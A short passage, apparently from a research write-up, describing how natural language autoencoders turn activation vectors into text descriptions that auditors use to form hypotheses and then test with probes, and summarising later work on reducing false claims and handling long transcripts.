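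Each description also requires generating about 500 tokens for a single activation vector, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor can instead use descriptions of a few tokens to form a hypothesis, then train a probe to test it on many more conversations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and made the method work better on long transcripts. All their measures improved early in training, but prolonged training could make the descriptions less useful for some audits.
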